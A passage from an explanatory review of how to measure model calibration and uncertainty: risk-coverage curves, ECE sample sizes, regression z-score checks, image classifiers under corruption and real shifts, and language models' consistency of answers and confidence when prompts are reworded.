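where $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With the original confidences, answering only the top row of the table gives 40% coverage and 10% risk. Adding the other rows one at a time raises coverage to 60%, 80% and 100%, and risk to 15%, 20% and 24%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other error measures in place of $e_i$, since a plain error rate is often misleading when some classes are rare.

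Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives confident errors too much weight. For example, if the most confident prediction is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100%. The paper divides the errors by all inputs instead of only the answered ones, which turns the 10% risk at 40% coverage into 4%. The area under the new curve is the average risk of an undetected error. Using it changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

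Traub and colleagues also point out that AUROC ignores how accurate the model is. It could therefore stay at 0.69 under perturbation while the number of errors doubled, so testers should report it with accuracy. Tests with reworded questions need further measures because they compare several answers to the same question.

### How much data is needed?

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, only errors larger than 10 points could be detected reliably.

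Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues explain in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) that it is impossible to guarantee that a model's calibration error is small without some assumption about how its accuracy depends on its confidence. A model might be right 95% of the time at a confidence of 80.1% and 60% of the time at 80.2%, and a finite sample may miss such a jump.

Two approaches make it possible to bound a model's calibration error. One is to assume a limit on how much accuracy goes up and down as confidence rises, which is reasonable if higher confidence never means lower accuracy. The other is to add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the relationship between confidence and accuracy smooth. Noise on a scale of about 1.6 percentage points hardly affected AUROC in three tasks. Even with the added noise, it took about ten million samples to bound the calibration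 error to about 0.02.

The researchers know of no better guaranteed method. They developed theirs for classifiers with two classes, but it should also work for the confidence in a chosen answer, since that answer is either right or wrong. Plain ECE did well on three of their four synthetic examples. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data they added, and a tester with real data cannot tell which kind of case they have.

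Most testers have far fewer samples, but 2,000 cases are still enough for some conclusions.

- **The overall calibration gap.** This needs no bins and has no upward bias. At 70% accuracy its standard error is about 1 point, so a gap of +15 points, like that of the first model in the worked example, is accurate to within about 2 points.
- **Whether the model is miscalibrated at all.** The tester can simulate a perfectly calibrated model by marking each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, then computing the ECE and repeating this many times. At 80% accuracy, with 20 bins of 100, chance alone gives about 3 points. A measured ECE of 3 points is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, while 10 points would be strong evidence.
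- **A cautious estimate of the size of the error.** The method of Berta and colleagues learns a correction from part of the test predictions and measures how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction makes the estimate too low on average, so the result is a lower bound in expectation. On test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases, its median estimate for two-class models was 84% of the true value.

Testers should also report a confidence interval for the ECE. They commonly get one with the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the ECE on many random resamples of the test set. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often when the calibration error is small. Their own intervals, for a squared version of ECE, were valid in simulations with only 100 predictions. If such an interval includes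 zero, the data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. With few cases, the test may just be too weak to detect miscalibration.

So 2,000 cases can show that a model is badly calibrated, but they can't guarantee that it is well calibrated.

### When the model predicts a number

A model that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, often gives an uncertainty $u_i$, which is meant to be the standard deviation of its error $E_i$. Dividing the error by the uncertainty gives the *z-score*, and the main check is the mean squared z-score:

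$$\text{ZMS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{E_i}{u_i} \right)^2$$

If the forecast is 20° with an uncertainty of 2° and the day reaches 23°, the z-score is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Over many forecasts, the squared z-scores should average 1. An average of 4 means errors are typically twice as large as the model's uncertainty estimates, and an average below 1 means the model is underconfident.

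Uncertainty estimates can be right on average but wrong for individual predictions. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) made a synthetic dataset with correct uncertainties, then replaced them with nearly constant ones of the right overall size. The z-scores (errors divided by predicted uncertainties) should have a variance of 1. Their variance was 1.02, so the dataset passed, although the uncertainties no longer showed which predictions were likely to have large errors. Pernot therefore repeats the check within groups of similar uncertainty (*consistency*) and groups of similar inputs (*adaptivity*). In a perturbation test, it is natural to group inputs by perturbation severity.

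Some models give an interval instead of a standard deviation. The tester then calculates the share of intervals that contain the true value. This share is called *coverage*, but it is a different quantity from the coverage in a risk-coverage curve. For 95% intervals, the share should be about 95%, both overall and within each group.

Another popular statistic is the correlation between the absolute error and the uncertainty. It should be positive, but it can't be expected to reach 1, because even a perfectly calibrated model will often make small errors when its uncertainty is large. To estimate the value a good model should reach, one can repeatedly draw artificial errors from the model's own uncertainties and compute the correlation, but this requires assuming a shape for the error distribution.

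Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, tested how much that assumption matters on nine datasets of physical and chemical properties. Whether the artificial errors came from a normal distribution or from one with more extreme values strongly affected the targets for the correlation and for the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), a counterpart of ECE that compares the typical error with the stated uncertainty in each bin. For at least seven of the nine datasets, the z-scores were clearly not normal, so assuming normality would have given the wrong targets. The ZMS has a target of 1 whatever the distribution, although extreme errors make it less precise.

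Pernot concludes that, when the error distribution is unknown, one can only check whether the correlation is positive, and that comparing correlations between datasets makes little sense. In a perturbation test, a drop in correlation from clean to perturbed inputs may therefore mean that the uncertainties have become less informative, or only that their spread has changed.

Pernot prefers a *confidence curve*, which resembles the risk-coverage curve. The tester removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and plots the root mean squared error of the rest. This error should keep falling. The reference curve for a calibrated model doesn't depend on the assumed error distribution, but it would with the mean absolute error.

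## Do image models stay accurate and calibrated as their inputs are corrupted?

Image models become less accurate as corruption gets stronger, and most also become more overconfident. Some newer models are underconfident on clean images, so their expected calibration error (ECE) falls along with their accuracy. A model's calibration on clean images therefore affects both how to interpret its test results and whether temperature scaling helps.

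### The 2019 experiment

Ovadia and colleagues began with MNIST's handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts. Accuracy fell similarly for every method, but Brier scores differed clearly. Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of a single value, did best under strong shift. It was the least accurate method on clean digits, but on shifted ones it was confidently wrong much less often. However, SVI was hard to train on larger tasks, and the methods ranked differently outside MNIST.

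The photograph tests used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Applying 16 types of corruption at five severities gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, across all the corrupted versions.

| | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
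|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on these corrupted photographs, but it helped less where the error was highest. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. The deep ensemble cut the upper quartile by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. Temperature scaling also did well on the clean test set, so good calibration there was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted images.

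The ensembles had ten members, but five gave most of the benefit, and going up to 50 added only a little. To test whether the ensembles did better simply because ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, the researchers trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These were no more accurate or better calibrated than the original single networks under medium and strong corruption. The control isn't exact, because doubling the filters multiplies the weights by about four, not ten.

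The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. The text model sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics, and the researchers checked whether it was more uncertain about posts from ten other topics. Uncertainty rose consistently only for the ensemble, and temperature scaling made little difference.

The advertising model predicted clicks from 13 numbers and 26 categories, such as codes for the advertiser or the device. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each category with a random one at a set probability. Temperature scaling worsened calibration here, raising the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points. The ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the categories were random, after which dropout was better. The ensemble's median ECE was only average, at 10.0 points. Random categories remove evidence about whether someone will click, so part of the loss in accuracy was unavoidable.

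### A replication, and why ensembles help

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an 18-layer network, five seeds and only the highest corruption severity. They also added BatchEnsemble, a substitute for a deep ensemble that uses fewer computing resources.

| | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 |
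|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4 | 55.8% | 32.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 | 57.8% | 25.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 | 57.5% | 20.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2 | 54.7% | 30.8 |

The deep ensemble was again the best calibrated of the methods, but that doesn't mean its probabilities were reliable, because an ECE of 20.6 points is still large. If all of that error is overconfidence, the ensemble was about 78% confident on average and right 57.5% of the time.

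BatchEnsemble saves memory by giving all members one shared table of weights $W$ per layer. Member $i$ has two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers of its own.

The drawback is that BatchEnsemble's members turn out nearly identical. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, they almost always gave the same answer, even on shifted digits. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a measure of disagreement between members was 0.176 for the deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. Averaging lowers confidence only where members disagree, so averaging near-copies barely lowers it. This supports the usual explanation that deep ensembles work because separately trained networks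 make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale.

### Models whose ECE falls as they get worse

Hekler and colleagues tested six ImageNet models, three older (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin) and three newer (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They used 95 corrupted test sets, made from 19 types of corruption at five severities, and two sets of unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

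As in 2019, the older models' ECE rose at every step of severity, but the newer models' ECE fell. On the natural photographs in ImageNet-V2, ECE likewise rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, it rose sharply in the older models and hardly changed in the newer ones. That comparison is unfair to ResNet, however, because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

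The reason is that the newer models, such as ConvNeXt, started out underconfident. Suppose such a model is 80% accurate at 70% confidence on clean images, and 72% accurate at 69% confidence on corrupted ones. Its calibration gap shrinks from −10 points to −3. If it is underconfident in every bin, its ECE falls from 10 points to 3.

Under corruption, the model makes 280 errors per 1,000 images instead of 200, but its confidence barely changes. Its ECE improves only because it was underconfident to begin with, so the drop in accuracy brings its accuracy closer to its confidence.

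Part of the improvement in the real models was genuine, because shift raised confidence relative to accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones. Separating this part from the rest requires the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each severity.

A model's ECE can also improve under corruption while its log loss, a proper scoring rule, gets worse. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) tested a Vision Transformer on clean ImageNet photographs and on ones corrupted at the highest severity. Its ECE, where lower is better, fell from 5.8 points on the clean images to 2.8 on the corrupted ones, but its log loss rose from 0.84 to 3.25. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true class therefore fell from 43% to 4%.

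### Why a correction fitted on clean images fails

Temperature scaling assumes that a given raw score corresponds to the same accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Corruption breaks this assumption. For example, answers given at 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time on sharp images but 70% of the time on blurred ones.

The effect is easy to calculate for a model with two classes that gives every answer in a test set the same confidence $c$. The chosen class then leads the other by a raw score of $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. Temperature scaling divides that lead by $T$, so the temperature that turns confidence $c$ into accuracy $a$ is

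$$T = \frac{\ln \frac{c}{1-c}}{\ln \frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

The table applies this to an overconfident model and to the underconfident model from the example above.

| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images: accuracy, confidence | 90%, 95% | 80%, 70% |
| Temperature fitted on clean images | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| Corrupted images: accuracy, confidence | 70%, 90% | 72%, 69% |
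| Temperature the corrupted images need | 2.59 | 0.85 |
| Gap on corrupted images, uncorrected | +20 points | −3 points |
| Gap on corrupted images, corrected | +14 points | +7 points |

Both models need a higher temperature on corrupted images than on clean ones. For the overconfident model, the fitted temperature lowers confidence, which removes some of the calibration error. For the underconfident model, it raises confidence, but corruption has already removed most of the underconfidence, so the correction turns the slight underconfidence that remains into larger overconfidence.

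The results fit this account well. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets of natural photographs. For EVA, one of the underconfident models, it raised ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. It also worsened EVA's calibration on the milder ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident for longer, still benefited on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A.

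Ziomek and colleagues found that temperature scaling worsened calibration on corrupted images for one model and improved it for another. For the Vision Transformer whose ECE had fallen to 2.8 points on corrupted images, temperature scaling raised it to 10.1. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 28.8 to 22.5. The same explanation would account for the harm on the advertising data in 2019 if that model was slightly underconfident on its clean data.

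More flexible corrections rely on the same assumption. Hekler and colleagues also tried isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve from confidence to accuracy instead of a single number. These gave the best results on clean ImageNet photographs, but their advantage shrank as the corruption became more severe. For the Vision Transformer at severity 5, they did worse than temperature scaling.

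A correction can worsen a model's calibration and still leave it better calibrated than other models. Even under severe shift, the newer models had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones. Developers choosing between models should therefore compare the final ECE as well as how much correction changed it.

The correction can instead depend on the input. Ziomek and colleagues measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, and blend the model's prediction with a vaguer fallback as the distance grows. They fit the blend on clean images alone, which works because some clean images are more unusual than others. When they removed the most unusual ones from the fitting data, results under shift were usually much worse than when they removed the same number at random.

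On corrupted ImageNet photographs, this correction gave the Vision Transformer an ECE of 2.1 points, compared with 10.1 with temperature scaling. The uncorrected model's ECE was 2.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from 2.1. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced the ECE from 28.8 points to 19.2, so most of the overconfidence remained. Developers can also fit the correction on perturbed images, but they risk tailoring it to the perturbations they chose.

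### Real shifts, and the price of caution

Roschewitz and colleagues asked whether such findings hold outside synthetic corruption. Their eight tasks cover a wide range:

- Four are medical: breast density from mammograms made by different scanners, chest X-rays from a different hospital database, eye disease from different cameras and countries, and tissue slides with different stains.
- Two test whether a model recognises new kinds of a familiar class.
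- One uses wildlife cameras in new places, and another replaces photographs with drawings and paintings.

Several of these shifts also change how common each class is, which a pure perturbation doesn't do.

For single models, the most reliable correction was a small variation on temperature scaling. The researchers added about one photograph of a texture for every ten clean images used for fitting. The textures were unrelated to the task, and the researchers labelled each as equally likely to belong to any class. This change worked at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data, and it helped even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

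The fit adjusts only one temperature, so it can account for the textures only by lowering confidence on every input. This helps on shifted images but can make the model underconfident on clean ones. Suppose the textures raise the temperature of the overconfident model in the table from 1.34 to 1.9. Its gap on corrupted images falls from +14 points to +6, while its gap on clean images goes from zero to −8. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. The better temperature depends on how many shifted images the model will receive in use, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

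Training methods that discourage high confidence had a similar effect. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability slightly below 100% for the true class, and entropy regularisation penalises predictions that concentrate on one class. Without any later correction, models trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After a correction, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

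Ensembles, formed by averaging random groups of three trained models, avoided the trade-off and improved calibration on both clean and shifted images. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the average gave better calibration on clean images. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. Scaling the average reverses that reduction, which appears as underconfidence on clean images. The texture images often made ensembles worse, perhaps because they lowered confidence that was already low enough.

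Shifts in content can also harm calibration more than corruption does. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corruption with subtype shift, where the test images show kinds of a class that were missing from the training data, such as new breeds of dog. Because stronger corruption lowers confidence more, the comparison uses corruptions at the strength that lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the subtype shift did. Mean confidence fell by 17.3 points under these corruptions but by only 9.9 under subtype shift.

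The calibration gap grew by about 7 points more under subtype shift. This is plausibly because blur and noise weaken the features a network uses, which lowers its raw scores, while a sharp picture of an unfamiliar breed still contains strong features, some of which are associated with the wrong class. A model that passes a corruption test could therefore still be badly overconfident on new content.

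### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used untrained random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, a common way to use such models. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities.

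| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, all 16 encoders | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| ECE, satellite and aerial encoders | 3.4 | 40 | 56 |
| ECE, ordinary-photograph encoders | 3.8 | 24 | 39 |

At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so high accuracy can't be expected. A model could still be calibrated by lowering its confidence to about 15%, but none came close. Motion blur did less damage. At severity 3, accuracy was still 66%, and the two groups had ECEs of 17 and 7 points.

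Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be best calibrated under cloud. The researchers ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again at cloud severity 3. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.07. For accuracy it was 0.39, so that ranking held up somewhat better. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement between the clean and corrupted rankings also fell as noise and blur became more severe.

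The satellite and aerial encoders had the higher ECE for every corruption at every severity, although they had trained on more relevant images. This may be because their internal representations changed less when the researchers corrupted the input. If the classifier receives almost the same numbers as before, its confidence is unlikely to fall much, even when its prediction is wrong. But one encoder, Panopticon, had stable representations and the fewest confident mistakes of this kind, so stability alone doesn't cause overconfidence. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training methods, and Lehmann and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause.

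Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, barely changed the satellite and aerial encoders' average ECE at cloud severity 3, which was 40.0 points without scaling and 40.3 with it. Scaling had large effects on some encoders, but in opposite directions. Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had nearly the same ECE on clean images, 6.2 and 6.4 points. Under cloud, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 6.6 points and raised Swin-Tiny's by 6.9. This is probably because Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident, which ECE doesn't distinguish.

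Ensembles helped only partly, and they made results worse for some encoders. This is weak evidence against deep ensembles, because the five members were linear classifiers that shared one encoder, so if cloud distorts the encoder's output, it affects all five. A more elaborate classifier, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off.

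### Does large-scale pretraining improve calibration on clean images?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about pretraining, in which a network trains on a very large collection of images before training on the actual task. Hekler and colleagues found that newer, heavily pretrained models were worse calibrated than older models on clean ImageNet photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues found that models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both clean and shifted images.

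The two studies made different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the model's starting weights. In one check, they compared two Vision Transformers of equal size and found that the pretrained one was better calibrated than the one trained from scratch. This is good evidence that pretraining helped on their tasks, although a large network trained from scratch on a modest dataset is a weak baseline.

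Hekler and colleagues compared trained models from a public library, which differ in many ways. Their well-calibrated older model, the Vision Transformer, had an ECE of 3.8 points and was also pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so whether a model was pretrained can't explain why ConvNeXt did worse, at 9.4 points. The researchers list architecture, the pretraining data and methods such as strong regularisation as possible causes, but say their study can't separate them.

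Other results suggest that the training method matters. Ziomek and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer with the same architecture and size as the one in Hekler's study, but its ECE fell under corruption while the ECE of Hekler's model rose. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether ECE rises or falls. Label smoothing and similar methods are obvious possible causes, since they reduce confidence, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that these methods often worsened calibration on clean images.

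The satellite study gives another reason not to rely much on ECE measured on clean images. The encoder with random filters had a clean ECE of 3.9 points, about the same as the pretrained encoders, although it was 10 points less accurate. Under the heaviest cloud, its ECE was the worst of all, at 82 points. In that setup, pretraining greatly improved calibration under cloud, a benefit that didn't show up in clean ECE.

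The evidence suggests that pretraining usually improves calibration over training the same network from scratch, but that the final training can still leave a model underconfident. The unusual fall in ECE under corruption also seems to depend on the task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions, ECE rose with the error rate, as it had in the older models. To settle the question, someone would have to train one architecture on one task with and without pretraining, and with and without strong regularisation, and report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for all four combinations.

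## Do language models keep their answers and confidence when a question is reworded?

Clouds can hide what a satellite picture shows, but rewording a question usually leaves all the information in place. A reliable language model should then give the same answer with the same confidence. Testers change the text in four main ways:

- A *paraphrase* uses other words for the same request, such as "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question".
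- *Reordering* moves parts of the prompt, for example by putting the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers.
- A *format* change alters the form of the reply, for example by asking for a confidence from 0 to 10 instead of a percentage.
- A *distractor* is an added sentence that has nothing to do with the question.

A language model can give the same answer in different words, such as "concave" and "a concave lens", so testers need a judge, often another language model, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. With an image classifier, they can simply compare the predicted classes.

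### Do the answers stay the same?

Even trivial changes to an instruction can change many of a model's answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models ten versions of a short instruction while keeping the question the same. The models always output the most probable next word, so random sampling didn't add to the differences. On TriviaQA, one of four sets of factual questions, an average of 8.8 of the ten versions led to the same answer as the default version. On PopQA, where the models were least accurate, only 6.4 did. These counts include the default itself, so the other nine versions changed the answer about 14% of the time on TriviaQA and 40% on PopQA. Many of the PopQA changes were probably from one wrong answer to another.

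The 11 models date from late 2024 to December 2025. Newer models are still not fully consistent, even on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related tasks. In one prompt, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 86% of the families on average. The weakest of the 18 had a gap of 80 points between what it could solve at least once and what it solved consistently.

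Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time, and longer runs less often. Some of the errors would therefore occur even if the tester repeated the identical prompt. The variants are also related tasks, not strict paraphrases, so some may be harder than others.

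The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The benchmark therefore measures how poorly models read pictures at least as much as how sensitive they are to wording.

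Still, small error rates matter when a model works through many steps without supervision. If the model gets each step right 97% of the time, a 23-step task fails more often than it succeeds, assuming errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result.

### How to get a confidence from a language model

An image classifier gives each class a probability, but a language model can write any text, so there is no fixed list of answers. It writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. This product penalises length, since ten tokens at 90% each come to only 35%. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens,

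$$c = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \right)^{1/T},$$

which is 90% in this example.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. Dixon (2026) gives a medical example in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. A model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, but 20% and 40% when the prompt is reworded. The most probable phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the patient needs urgent attention, and their combined probability stays at 60%.

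The P(True) method avoids some of this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True".

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the language model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. Training the probe requires questions with known answers.

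Finally, one can ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of its confidence. This takes more computation, and a model that keeps making the same mistake will look confident.

### Three measures of how confidence reacts to language

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 1,000 questions from each of the Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. They left out agreement among repeated answers because their measures already compare several answers to each question.

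*Robustness* concerns the instruction. For each question, the researchers take the instructions that led to the same answer as the default and compute the standard deviation of the confidence across them, $\text{SD}_i$. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i.$$

A score of 0.95 means that confidence typically varied by about 5 percentage points.

*Stability* concerns the answer's wording. The researchers keep the instruction fixed, sample ten answers with some randomness, and group them by meaning. They then apply the same formula to the confidences within the largest group.

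*Sensitivity* measures whether confidence changes when the meaning does. If $L_i$ is the largest group of answers to question $i$, $S_i$ the smallest, and $D(A, B)$ the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from $A$ and one from $B$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl| D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i) \bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Eight mean Canberra, four with 90% confidence and four with 80%, and two are Sydney, with 40% confidence. The standard deviation of confidence among the Canberra answers is 5 percentage points, so stability is 0.95. Confidence differs by an average of 45 points between Canberra and Sydney answers and by 5 points among the Canberra answers, so sensitivity is the difference, 0.40.

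### A confidence that ignores the answer

Why add these to calibration and discrimination? Xia and colleagues show the reason with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question has its own chance $q$ of being answered correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compare four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
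|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's $q$, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% with probability $q$, otherwise 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second row is the important one. This estimator never looks at the answer, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers to questions with $q = 0.7$ are right. Its Brier score is the average of $q(1-q)$, which is 1/6. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions. The density of $q$ is $2q$ among right answers and $2(1-q)$ among wrong ones, so a right answer has the higher confidence with probability

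$$\int_0^1 2q \, (2q - q^2) \, dq = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

Such an estimator would be quite useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same question, and neither ECE nor AUROC over the whole test set reveals that limitation.

### Most methods are stable but insensitive

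The real methods had high robustness and stability but low sensitivity. These are the results for five of them on PopQA, averaged over the models, with ECE in percentage points:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated number | 61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
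| Probe reading the end of the answer | 14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe reading the end of the question | 8 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last probe is a real version of the simulated estimator that ignores the answer. It reads the hidden states before the model has written anything, so its sensitivity must be zero, yet it had the best average ranking across all the measures and question sets. The stated number was very robust and very badly calibrated, as expected of a number that hardly ever changes. Across all methods and models, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80, so a high score on one usually came with a low score on the other. Larger models did only slightly better, and not consistently.

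Confidence can swing widely between instructions even when average robustness is 0.95. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered "the anode" to a chemistry question, P(True) was 100% under five of the ten instructions and 0% under the other five. Rewording the instruction to answer changed the stated confidence by only about 1.4 points on average, but changing the format of the request for confidence changed it by 8.7 points. Some of the larger change may come from converting phrases such as "highly likely" into numbers.

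Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. If a model answers "Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once, both answers should get low confidence, but sensitivity is higher when their confidences differ. The measure also ignores the direction of the change. When asked which lens is thicker at its edges, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stated 100% confidence in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% in the right one, "concave", which gave it a perfect sensitivity of 1.

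There is some evidence that sensitivity reflects correctness on average. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for P(True) and from 0.17 to 0.27 for the probe on the answer. It hardly changed for the other methods. A tester who has the right answers could test this directly by measuring how often the right answer to a question gets more confidence than a wrong answer to the same question.

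### Paraphrase and the order of evidence

Dixon changed how the evidence was presented, whereas Xia and colleagues changed only the instruction. Dixon used artificial scenarios with three possible states whose exact probabilities were known. The method adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and then applies a calibration fitted on separate scenarios. With this calibration, the spread of the phrase probabilities had a correlation of 0.74 with the true uncertainty, compared with practically none (−0.001) without it.

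Dixon tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and one from July 2024, on 24 scenarios with two runs each. After a paraphrase, the estimated probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for the first model and 100% for the second. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, these shares fell to 70.8% and 81.3%, although the prompt contained the same information. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few scenarios, but the result is a good reason to test reordering as well as paraphrases.

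Stability alone proves little, so Dixon also made changes that should affect the models' estimates. In 12 scenarios, an irrelevant administrative sentence shifted about 5 percentage points of probability between answers in one model and 7 in the other. Contradictory evidence shifted 17 and 26 points, respectively, and the estimate moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of the runs.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

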